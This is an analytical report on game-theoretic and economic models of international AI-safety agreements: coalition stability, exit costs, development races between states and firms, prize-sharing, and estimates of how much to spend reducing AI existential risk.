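Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, tested uniform commitments in the laboratory. Groups of four people could invest in a common project. Group members differed in how much money they had, in what investing cost them and in how much they benefited. They first chose whether to join negotiations, and the experimenters compared three types of talks:

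- **Individual commitments.** Each participant decided how much to promise.
- **Tailored commitments.** The participants had to agree unanimously on a list with a separate amount for each of them.
- **A uniform commitment.** Each participant proposed one minimum for everyone, and the lowest proposal became binding on all who had joined.

When the experimenters enforced commitments, investment reached 83 per cent of the best possible level under the uniform commitment, 48 per cent under tailored commitments and 45 per cent under individual ones. Participation hardly differed, at 82, 88 and 83 per cent respectively. Tailored commitments did badly mainly because only 43 per cent of the talks ended in agreement. When those talks succeeded, commitments averaged 87 per cent of the best level, close to the 89 per cent under the uniform rule. The uniform commitment also did best without enforcement.

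The lowest-proposal rule worked well because each person could raise everyone's contribution by raising their own, without any risk of having to contribute more than the others. Whether it would work between states depends on how different they are. It would fail in the example of X and Y, because Y would propose no more than the 3 it already supplies, X would go on supplying 6, and the treaty would change nothing. The experiment therefore supports uniform standards among parties that all gain from doing more together, but it doesn't show that a uniform standard can bring in a state that loses from it.

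A rule can also be uniform without requiring equal effort. Schmidt and Ockenfels were interested in a common carbon price, which leads countries to cut emissions by different amounts. X and Y could similarly adopt every safety measure that costs less than 12 per unit, which would produce the efficient efforts of 12 and 6. Such a rule is harder to apply to AI because governments can count tonnes of carbon dioxide but have no accepted unit of AI safety.

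### Why large agreements unravel

With more than two states, a government also has to consider what the others will do if it stays out. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) asked how many countries would sign an agreement that no outside authority could enforce. In this theory, a coalition of signatories is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

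In a model with N identical states, each unit of effort is worth 1 to every state, and supplying e units costs a state e²/2. A state outside the agreement counts only its own benefit, so it supplies 1 unit. If m states form a coalition, they count the benefit to all m members, so each supplies m units.

If one member leaves, it cuts its own effort from m to 1. The m − 1 remaining members each cut theirs from m to m − 1, because they now have one fewer member's benefit to consider. The total therefore falls by 2(m − 1), and the leaver loses that much protection. It also saves the difference between its old cost and its new one, or (m² − 1)/2. A member is at least as well off staying if

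2(m − 1) ≥ (m² − 1)/2.

Dividing both sides by m − 1 gives 2 ≥ (m + 1)/2, so m can be at most 3.

| Members | Protection lost by leaving | Cost saved by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 |

As a coalition grows, the cost a member saves by leaving rises faster than the protection it loses, so leaving becomes more attractive. With three members, each is indifferent between staying and leaving, and economists usually assume that it stays. This limit of three members doesn't depend on the number of states in the world or on the exact values of the benefit and cost.

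The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization has published a worked example with ten countries. Without an agreement, they earn 38,000 in total. Full cooperation would raise this to 200,000, but the stable agreement has only three members and raises it to 57,200, which is 12 per cent of the possible gain. Each member earns 4,600 and each outsider earns 6,200. A fourth country would earn 5,600 if it joined, so it stays out.

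The number of countries that sign depends on what is assumed about benefits and costs. If the benefit of additional effort levels off, anywhere from none to all of the countries may sign. But according to the FAO text, when there are many countries, most of them sign only if cooperation would have gained them little. Barrett's second model, in which countries interact repeatedly, also suggests that agreements can do little when many countries share a resource.

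Changing how the gains are divided doesn't easily make large coalitions stable. *The Impact of Surplus Sharing on the Stability of International Climate Coalitions* (Weikard, Finus and Altamirano-Cabrera, 2004) used a model with 12 world regions to compare several rules, including division by current emissions, population and historical responsibility. Only small coalitions were stable under every rule, but the rule affected which regions joined, since a region with a larger share of the gains had more reason to stay.

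Real treaties often have far more than three members, as Harstad points out, so the model must leave something out. Its assumption about what happens after a state leaves may be wrong. In Barrett's model, the remaining members carry on with slightly less effort. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, contrast this with an approach by Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens, in which any departure ends the agreement. No country then gains by leaving, so all of them can stay in the agreement.

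A mutual safety commitment that lapses as soon as one party leaves gives each party a reason to stay. In the FAO example, each country earns 20,000 when all ten cooperate. A country that leaves would earn 32,600 if the other nine carried on, but only 3,800 if they all stopped. But the threat to stop is hard to believe. Stopping would cut the payoff of each of the nine from 16,600 to 3,800, so they would be tempted to continue without the country that left.

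States may find a gradual threat easier to believe, such as a matching commitment, in which each country promises to do more if others do more. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* shows in a model that such commitments can raise effort and welfare among countries that act strategically. The paper presents such commitments as a possible approach to other public goods that are hard to protect through enforcement.

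### When few states build frontier AI

A limit of three signatories matters much less if only two or three states build frontier AI. In Barrett's model, if there are only two or three identical states, all of them sign. Two states also avoid the problem of an empty threat, because if one leaves the treaty, no coalition remains to carry on.

Small numbers also have a practical advantage. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), which concerns deals between AI laboratories, notes that having few laboratories makes it easier to identify partners and notice violations. Drafting and verifying each deal is still costly.

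An agreement can include every AI-developing state and still produce too little safety for the world. Suppose states X and Y are identical, as in Barrett's model, and eight other states benefit from AI safety just as much but can't supply any. Acting alone, X and Y supply 1 unit each. Together they supply 2 each, because they count each other's benefit. To account for the benefit to all ten states, they should supply 10 each. Their treaty is stable and includes every state that can supply safety, but it produces a total of 4 units instead of 20. The other eight states could pay X and Y to supply more, if they overcame free riding among themselves.

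The agreement could also become less stable as more states learn to build frontier AI. If four identical developers formed a coalition, one would leave. A treaty between today's leading AI developers would therefore need terms that give later developers a reason to join.

AI-developing states also differ from one another, and economists disagree about whether such differences help. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010), which applies the theory to space debris, cites work by Barrett and by Matthew McGinty in which differences in costs and benefits allow larger agreements. Grabisch and colleagues cite a less hopeful model by Yulia Pavlova and Aart de Zeeuw, in which large coalitions are stable only if they include countries that contribute little, so membership grows much more than protection does.

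In *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*, Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022) modelled countries that differ only in population. At most two countries form a coalition, typically the two largest. The model also predicts that larger countries will set higher carbon prices, because more of the benefit stays within their borders. They did not find this pattern in carbon prices from 2020 when they controlled for income and other differences between countries.

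Schmidt and colleagues conclude that governments may have other reasons for weak climate policies, such as lobbying or fear of losing industries to competitors. If the same is true of AI, changing who pays might not be enough to bring a government into an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), for example, models an AI agreement between two major states or blocs in which the parties are tempted to leave because leaving improves their chance of winning the race.

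### Exit costs and the division of gains

Grabisch and colleagues extend the standard theory with a cost of leaving an agreement and a rule for dividing the gains that depends on how the agreement formed. In their model, countries join or leave one at a time. A country joins if doing so raises its payoff and leaves if the benefit of leaving exceeds the exit cost. The more a country stands to gain from a move, the more likely it is to move next. The process usually ends in a coalition that no country wants to join or leave.

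The main example has four countries, three of which suffer from pollution. When countries can leave freely, the process always ends with a coalition of two vulnerable countries. Total emissions then fall from 15.65 to 14.40, while full cooperation would reduce them to 11.25. For AI, the fourth country could be a state that builds advanced systems but whose government sees little danger in them.

The fourth country earns 4.50 if it stays outside an agreement among the other three, but 3.08 if it joins them, before any sharing of gains. An exit penalty of at least 1.424 cancels the benefit of leaving and makes the full coalition stable. The penalty could be a payment or damage to the country's reputation.

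However, a coalition that would be stable may not form. The exit cost keeps members in but gives outsiders no reason to join, so the two-country coalitions are stable as well. If each country considers only its next move, the paper's probabilities give an 81 per cent chance that the coalition stops growing at two members. It reaches all four only when the fourth country happens to join first. Grabisch and colleagues argue that farsighted countries would choose this path, because the vulnerable countries end up better off and the fourth no worse off. In AI, that would mean persuading the least worried government to join first.

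Under the sharing rule, each country receives the amount it adds to the coalition's joint payoff when it joins. The table shows this amount averaged over the orders in which the full coalition can form.

| Country | No agreement | All four, before sharing | All four, after sharing | If it alone leaves, before exit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.57 | 13.41 | 12.94 | 13.33 |
| 2 | 6.07 | 7.91 | 7.44 | 7.83 |
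| 3 | 1.57 | 3.41 | 2.94 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 4.50 | 3.08 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

In effect, each vulnerable country gives up about 0.47 so that the fourth gets what it would have had outside. All four then meet the participation condition compared with no agreement. But each of the first three would gain about 0.40 by leaving while the others carried on. No division can satisfy everyone without a penalty for leaving, because the payoffs from leaving (last column) add up to 29.0 and the coalition has only 27.8 to share.

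The division still affects how large the exit cost must be. In the paper, countries ignore the shared gains when they decide whether to leave. If they considered those gains, the exit cost needed to hold the coalition together would fall from 1.42 to about 0.40, and the best possible division would lower it further, to about 0.30. Transfers and penalties can therefore partly replace each other, which is useful when states can't agree on severe penalties.

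The sharing rule can give more to countries that join later, because a new member adds more to a larger coalition. One country, for example, gets 11.81 if it joins second and 14.37 if it joins last. Governments that expected this rule would have a reason to wait, and an AI agreement might not withstand the delay.

The other members must also be willing to impose the penalty for leaving. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance, but that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. Members of an AI agreement could instead withhold some of its benefits from a state that leaves. Cutting off that state's access to shared safety tools would be a poor choice, because its systems could become more dangerous to everyone. Taking away its share of commercial gains would avoid that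 problem, but the penalty would work only if those gains were large enough to matter to the state.

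## Race models: when safety spending changes who leads

A payment between states can make up for an uneven split of financial costs, but it can't easily make up for lost time. Suppose X is six months ahead of Y in building a powerful AI system, and a treaty requires eight months of extra safety testing in total. If each state tests for four months, X is still six months ahead. If X does all the testing, Y ends up two months ahead. Even if Y refunded everything X spent on the tests, X would still have lost its lead.

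A competitor that moves computing power and staff from capability research to safety work lowers its own chance of being first. Economists and political scientists study this problem with race models. How states divide the burden of safety work can then affect who wins and how safe the winning system is, as well as which states sign the agreement.

### Spending a lead on safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of this kind, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. As described in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), each competitor has a level of capability, x, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The competitor with the highest performance, x − s, wins, and its system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

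Suppose there are two competitors, and the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than the laggard's. In every row of the table, their safety levels add up to 1.5.

| Safety of leader and laggard | Winner | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.75 | Leader | 25% |
| 0.84 and 0.66 | Leader | 16% |
| 1 and 0.5 | Laggard | 50% |

In this model, only the winner's safety matters, so the best division gives the leader as much of the safety work as it can do without losing the race. If the leader's safety effort exceeds the laggard's by more than the 0.2 lead, the less careful laggard wins.

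Without an agreement, both would choose much less safety. Suppose winning without a disaster is worth 1 to a competitor, losing without one is worth 0.5, and a disaster is worth 0. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent probability of disaster. To overtake it, the laggard would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, which would make winning worth less than 0.2. Losing is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the laggard doesn't try. If the leader were any more careful, the laggard would overtake it. If losing were as bad as a disaster, the leader would choose a safety level of only 0.2, and the probability of disaster would rise to 80 per cent.

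A harmonised standard requiring full safety from both would preserve the lead and remove the danger. The leader's payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the laggard's from 0.2 to 0.5, so the treaty would meet the participation condition without a transfer. But the laggard could then win by secretly cutting its safety to just under 0.8, which would raise its payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.8. This gain is the incentive to defect, meaning to break the agreement while the other side keeps to it.

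Emery and colleagues add luck to the model, so a competitor, whether a firm or a state, is no longer certain to win with a slight advantage. They find that both sides generally cut safety more when a small advantage does more to improve the odds of winning, because the cuts are then more likely to win the race.

Emery and colleagues also study what competitors know about each other. Armstrong and his co-authors had found that public knowledge of everyone's capability can be more dangerous between bitter rivals than each side knowing only its own, because rivals who discover that they are close cut safety to get ahead. Emery and colleagues find the opposite when luck plays a large enough part in the race, because competitors who learn that they are far apart have little to gain from cutting safety. Inspectors who verify a treaty could therefore raise or lower the danger by revealing how close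 the race is.

The loser's systems can also cause harm. When the risk of disaster depends on both sides' safety efforts, each side can free-ride on the other's caution. Suppose losing is nearly as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1) and neither side knows its own capability. By the formula in the draft, competitors choose 45 per cent less safety when both sides' efforts count equally than when only the winner's counts, unless the maximum safety level limits their choice. Each side can therefore free-ride on the other's safety work while also trying to overtake it.

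### How the gap between states affects the danger

The competitors in these models choose once, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states make repeated choices as their technical knowledge grows. In each period, a state can wait or deploy the technology. If it knows enough, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. More powerful versions improve a state's chance of winning but carry a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. At the highest level of knowledge, deployment is safe.

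A disaster costs each state 1, and losing the race costs a state e, called the enmity between the states, which is less than 1. If two tied states both wait for the safe version, each has an even chance of losing, so its expected loss is e/2. Suppose a state could instead deploy a weaker version that has a 50 per cent chance of ending the race at once, including a 1 per cent chance of disaster. Deploying early would halve its expected loss from losing the race, to e/4, but add 0.01 for the risk of disaster. Waiting is better only if e is below 0.04, so even mild enmity can be enough to start a risky race.

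At higher levels of enmity, the danger depends on how capable the laggard is. If the laggard has little chance of winning with its current technology, it waits, and the danger rises when it catches up. But if losing would be very costly and its technology is good enough to win, the laggard may gamble on a version it barely understands. In that case, catching up would make it more cautious.

A treaty that makes the leader do most of the waiting narrows the gap between the leader and the laggard. This helps when the laggard is desperate and capable, but can make things worse when the laggard would otherwise have held back. Stafford and colleagues suggest that reducing enmity may work better than adjusting the gap. In their model, lower enmity never raises the overall risk in the safest equilibrium.

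Their model also complicates the case for sharing safety research. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful versions whenever the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17 per cent. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, only the laggard holds back. Above 20 per cent, both hold back until one of them learns more. A safety method that cuts the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would raise the overall danger, because both states would start using technology they had considered too risky.

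Larger improvements do reduce the danger, and so do improvements to technology that states would deploy anyway. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety method until it is good enough to reduce the danger. The earlier calculation in which shared knowledge lowered the hazard for both states didn't allow for states changing their behaviour in response to safety improvements.

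The assumption that the highest level of knowledge is perfectly safe gives states a strong reason to wait. An extension without this assumption produced largely similar results. Another assumption is that a laggard can win at any time if its deployment succeeds, however far ahead its rival is. Laggards would have less reason to gamble if a large lead were impossible to overcome.

### Paying a laggard with knowledge

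A leader might prefer to offer its rival money or technical knowledge to stop racing. Stafford and Trager (2022) compare the two offers in *The IAEA Solution*. In their model, two states choose in each period whether to do AI research, which costs money and sometimes causes accidents that harm both. At some unknown point, one more discovery produces transformative AI, which gives the state that reaches it first a lasting strategic advantage.

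Under a knowledge-sharing deal, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the laggard starts its own research or the leader stops sharing, both go back to racing. The leader pays for all the research, and the laggard gives up its chance of reaching transformative AI first. Both benefit from fewer accidents because only one state is trying out new technology.

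The laggard has to be close enough to worry the leader, but not so close that the laggard would rather race. In one example, the deal works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it prefers to race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to stop sharing. Lower stakes don't necessarily help. When Stafford and Trager make losing less harmful in this example, the leader no longer wants to share, however far behind the laggard is.

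If the leader pays the laggard cash not to race, the deal can fail in cases where sharing knowledge would work. With cash, the gap between them grows with each discovery the leader makes. Eventually the laggard will be too far behind to race, and the leader can stop paying. The laggard expects this and would start racing before that point. The leader expects that and would stop paying even earlier, so the deal never begins. This happens when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably still far off. Under other conditions, only a cash deal works.

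The earlier two-state treaty in which Y paid X 13.5 assumed that both sides would keep their promises. In a race, a transfer must also leave the receiving state able to respond if the payments stop. Sharing knowledge does this by keeping the laggard close to the leader, but that closeness also makes the laggard more dangerous if the deal breaks down.

Stafford and Trager see a precedent in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Several countries that could have built a bomb within a decade insisted on this access. But Stafford and Trager also cite evidence that countries that received technical help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. An AI deal could have the same problem, since knowledge useful for ordinary applications may also help a state build more dangerous systems.

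The deal doesn't always need perfect monitoring. In an extension of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, but for some parameter values it still prefers to cooperate because doing its own research is expensive and an accident could expose the secret work.

### When a pause is in each state's interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask whether self-interest would lead two states to agree to stop developing superintelligence. Each state chooses once between racing and pausing. The chance of disaster is 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. A safe win is worth 1, and C is the loss from a disaster on the same scale.

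In their main example, the winner takes everything and technological uncertainty is low. The table, calculated from their formulas, gives the lowest value of C at which each state would pause. In the unequal case, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

| State | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
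| Leader | Any cost | 1.4 |
| Laggard | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Two equal states both race if they rate the harm from a disaster below 1.6. If they rate it above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, each would do what it expected the other to do, so a mutual safety commitment could move them from racing to pausing without changing what either wants.

The gain from defecting first can still be large. In the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, a state that races while its equal pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. If it wins, it faces a 15 per cent risk of disaster, so defecting is worthwhile only if C is below 1.6. The 2025 paper on hardware-enabled guarantees also models the temptation to defect first.

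When the states are unequal, a joint pause preserves the leader's advantage, so the laggard is harder to persuade. If C is 2, for example, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The laggard would pause too if a safe loss were worth at least 0.34 to it instead of nothing. A treaty could try to achieve this by giving the loser access to the winner's technology or a share of the gains. Both states could then have the same obligation to pause, with the sharing rule making it acceptable to the laggard.

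Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control over AI as harmful, which would make a pause more likely. They cite expert statements, opinion polls and new government institutes for AI safety. This evidence indicates growing concern, but it doesn't show how a government would weigh a disaster against losing to a rival. They also assume that pausing removes all risk, which favours a pause. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

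### Racing, pacing or both

Development can also slow down without stopping. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which would give safety research time to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

Each firm can develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1 and can change its speed at any time. The highest safe level of capability rises at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while neither firm exceeds that level. Once the more advanced firm does, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Pacing means staying at the safe level and advancing at speed g, and racing means advancing at speed 1.

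A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If one firm paces while its rival races, its profit growth falls by (1 − g)α. These two amounts determine which outcomes are stable. The table gives an example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

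| Hazard from racing | In the example | Stable outcomes for two equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two amounts | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

If the hazard rises as the firms move further beyond the safe level, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable. The table covers equilibria in which firms base their decisions only on their current positions.

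A mutual safety commitment is most useful when the hazard is in the middle range. Both firms would then be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about by slowing down on its own. They can sustain an agreed pace by each threatening to race forever if either departs from it. The threat is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that races. When the hazard is below the lower limit of this range, the threat fails because both firms would rather race together than pace together.

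The firms can divide the waiting unequally. If one is ahead, the pacing strategy is for the leader to slow down while the laggard races to catch up, and then for both to pace together. The leader accepts this only if it expects its rival to stop racing once they are level, and if safety isn't too far behind. In one example where the rival never stops racing, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races. A treaty under which the United States waited for China would have a similar problem, and it would need to bind China as soon as China caught up.

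Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain because it reduces the growth that firms give up. If the hazard is constant at 0.45 beyond the safe level and the speed of safety progress, g, is 0.5, racing is the only stable outcome. If g rises to 0.8, the two limits fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and pacing becomes the only stable outcome. Safety research that states fund together could therefore support a separate promise to slow down, as long as it doesn't take too much from their own developers. But in the version of the model where the hazard rises steadily with distance from the safe level, even safety progress close to the maximum speed doesn't rule out racing.

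Secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm may build an advanced model internally and deploy it only later, so that its rival doesn't notice the defection until deployment. Meanwhile, the defector builds up a lead that it keeps even if the rival starts racing too. With a constant hazard of 0.6 and the other values as before, including an interest rate of 3, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that pacing can be sustained with a detection delay of up to about 0.09 time units. With a hazard of 0.9, the limit is about 0.61, or seven times as long. The units are arbitrary, but the comparison suggests that governments need faster detection when the danger seems smaller. Fudenberg and Koh mention outside evaluators working inside companies as one way to shorten the delay.

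### Sharing the prize

A treaty can also make winning less important. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states that decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. The state that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. The system has a value of V if it is safe, which happens with probability π. The leader pays an entry cost, I, and both states bear the same expected loss from a disaster, L. The follower receives a share, S, of the system's value:

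leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − L − I

follower's payoff = SπV − L

L appears in both payoffs, so it drops out when a state compares leading with following. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Suppose I is 1 and L is 2, perhaps because there is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster in which each state would lose 10. If the winner takes everything, leading is better than following once V exceeds 1.25, but the leader can expect a gain only if V is above 3.75. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region, where a state deploys first even though it expects a net loss. If V is 3, the leader expects to lose 0.6 and the follower 2.

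Sharing the prize makes being second less costly. The two states together gain from deployment only if πV is greater than I + 2L. To prevent either from deploying earlier, a treaty has to make leading no better than following until πV reaches that level. The leader's advantage over the follower is (1 − 2S)πV − I, so the required share satisfies

(1 − 2S)(I + 2L) = I, which gives S = L/(I + 2L).

With an entry cost of 1 and an expected loss of 2, the follower must receive 2/5, or 40 per cent.

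| Follower's share | Leading beats following above V = | Leader expects a gain above V = |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 20% | 2.08 | 4.69 |
| 40% | 6.25 | 6.25 |

At a share of 40 per cent, the suicide region disappears, and the states deploy only when they gain together. The required share rises with the expected loss, from 25 per cent for a loss of 0.5 to about 48 per cent for a loss of 10, but never reaches half. At an equal split, following is always better than leading because only the leader pays the entry cost, so each state might wait indefinitely for the other. Tan considers it reasonable to risk too much delay when the danger is existential.

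The paper contains two small errors that don't affect these results. The condition for the suicide region should be L > IS/(1 − 2S), without V, and the expression for the region's width has its two terms in the wrong order.

The cancellation effect depends on the assumption that the other state is about to deploy. At a value of 3, a state that deploys first expects to lose 0.6, but if neither state deploys, neither loses anything. A state that trusts its rival to wait should therefore wait too. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as given. Tan reports that Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon modelled states that choose before a race begins and found that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. The two models thus differ mainly in whether a state can still expect its rival to hold back.

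Mistrust of a rival's safety work can make the problem worse. Suppose each state thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. If a disaster would mean a loss of 10, deploying first appears to reduce a state's expected loss by 10 × 0.1 = 1, which equals the entry cost. In a winner-take-all race, each state would then want to be first at any positive value of V. Shared test results could reduce this pressure if they convinced each state that the other's system was no more dangerous than its own.

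Tan also considers making the leader deposit money that it would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster to one state, which he admits is impossible for a global catastrophe, though smaller deposits would still help. Inspections could calm the early stages of the race but intensify it near the end, when a laggard learns that its rival is almost ready. He therefore recommends combining inspections with prize-sharing.

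However, the follower may not believe a promise to share the prize. The model assumes that winning brings overwhelming power, and a state with that much power could refuse to hand over 40 per cent of the gains. Benefit-sharing clauses that delay payment until after the race don't solve this problem, so a treaty would have to give the follower something the leader couldn't easily take back, such as joint ownership from the start.

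### From firms to states

Most of these models describe states or competitors in general, but Fudenberg and Koh model firms. They say their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. They also describe *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn as a model in which firms make a single, final decision and may sacrifice safety to finish first. Such a model can explain why firms sacrifice safety, but it can't be used to test a promise that depends on how the other side behaves later.

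Governments may care more about a disaster than firms do. A firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model loses only its future profits, while a government may also count the harm to its citizens. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took harm to citizens into account.

States may also be more hostile to each other than firms are. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this would bring β closer to α, because a rival's progress would cancel more of the benefit a state gets from its own progress. If β rises from 1 to 1.8 in the earlier example, the lower limit for pacing falls from 0.5 to 0.1, while the upper limit stays at 1. Pacing becomes possible at much lower levels of danger because the two sides gain little from racing together, but racing also remains stable. Such rivals would have more to gain from a mutual commitment, and the result would depend heavily on whether each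 believed the other would keep it.

A state is also less unified than a player in a model. Several companies in the same country may be racing one another, so a government that promises to pace development has to restrain all of them. Roussel and colleagues add that elections can lead governments to favour short-term gains over the country's long-term interest. A treaty could therefore meet the participation condition for a country as a whole and still fail because that country's government or leading companies would do better by racing.

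## Numerical models: how large the total should be and where restraint must fall

Race models explain why competitors cut safety, but they rarely estimate how much states should spend or how long they should wait. A few economists have tried to estimate both. They had to make assumptions about how large the danger is and how well safety work reduces it, so their results are better for comparing policies than for setting a budget.

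### The price of avoiding a 1 per cent risk

Faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent during the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of its GDP through reduced economic activity. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks how much spending on AI risk the same reasoning would justify.

He starts with the value of a statistical life, which is the total people pay for small reductions in risk that together avoid one expected death. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 10,000, they pay $10 million to avoid one expected death. American agencies use values of about this size when they assess safety rules. At $10 million per death avoided, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over 10 to 20 years,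 that amount equals 6 to 12 per cent of GDP a year.

That is the most people would pay to remove the whole risk. How much they should spend depends on how far spending reduces the risk. Jones has no measurements of this, so he assumes a curve. In his baseline case, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. The best level of spending is then 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

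| Assumption | Optimal spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere between 0 and 2 per cent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, and it was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs. It was zero in 33.1 per cent of the runs, mostly those in which the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When Jones raised the maximum risk to 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent of GDP, and only 12.8 per cent of the runs gave zero.

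The shares in this draft, dated March 2025, are hard to reconcile with Jones's value of life. Spending 15.8 per cent of $85,000 a year for ten years costs each person about $134,000. This lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. Jones seems to have mixed units. An income of 1 means ten years' income when he calculates what spending achieves, but one year's income when he values a life.

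With consistent units, his formula recommends no spending against a risk of 1 per cent. It begins to recommend spending at a risk of about 2.4 per cent. Optimal spending is 8.3 per cent of GDP for a risk of 5 per cent and 15.8 per cent for a risk of 10 per cent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. His case for very large spending still holds at those estimates, but at his own baseline risk it holds only if safety work is more effective than he assumes.

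A government can also judge a single programme without knowing the whole curve. At a value of $10 million per life, a programme that costs $100 per person, or about 0.12 per cent of GDP, is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by 1 in 100,000.

### Paying to remove the risk altogether

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate what humanity would be willing to pay to eliminate the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. The probability of such an outcome is informally called "p(doom)". They imagine a planner who acts for everyone and gives up the same share of consumption every year, for ever.

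In one of the main cases, advanced AI makes the economy grow by 30 per cent a year, and the planner discounts future welfare by 3 per cent a year. Removing a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction is then worth 87.5 per cent of all consumption. Even with only a 1 per cent chance of immediate extinction and a 1 per cent chance of extinction 50 years later, the planner would give up 25 per cent of all consumption.

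These are upper limits on the price of complete safety, so they correspond to Jones's $100,000, not his optimal spending. A planner willing to pay 87.5 per cent might still find no project worth funding. The figures are high partly because extinction would destroy an extremely rich future. If growth were 5 per cent instead of 30, the planner would give up 71 per cent. The published numbers also imply that people now consume about 47,000 times what they need to survive, which makes life look very valuable. But with a ratio of 100 and growth of 30 per cent, the formula still gives 77 per cent.

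Growiec and Prettner briefly consider how countries would share the cost. If each paid in proportion to its consumption, the United States' share of the price for avoiding certain extinction in 100 years would be $17.3 trillion a year, or 64 per cent of its GDP, which is more than any treaty could collect.

A more risk-averse planner, which Growiec and Prettner consider more realistic, would build such AI only if the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28 per cent. For this planner, safety investment would consist mainly of delay.

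### When a state's own benefit is enough

Jones's model has a single decision-maker, so nobody can free-ride, but it is easy to add several states. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent, the units are consistent, and the world consists of equal states whose spending adds to a common total. Each state counts only the lives of its own people.

| Number of equal states acting alone | Each state's spending, share of GDP | Remaining risk |
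|---|---|---|
| One, or any number in full cooperation | 15.8% | 6.7% |
| Two | 8.3% | 7.8% |
| Three | 3.8% | 8.8% |
| Four | 0.6% | 9.8% |
| Five or more | 0 | 10% |

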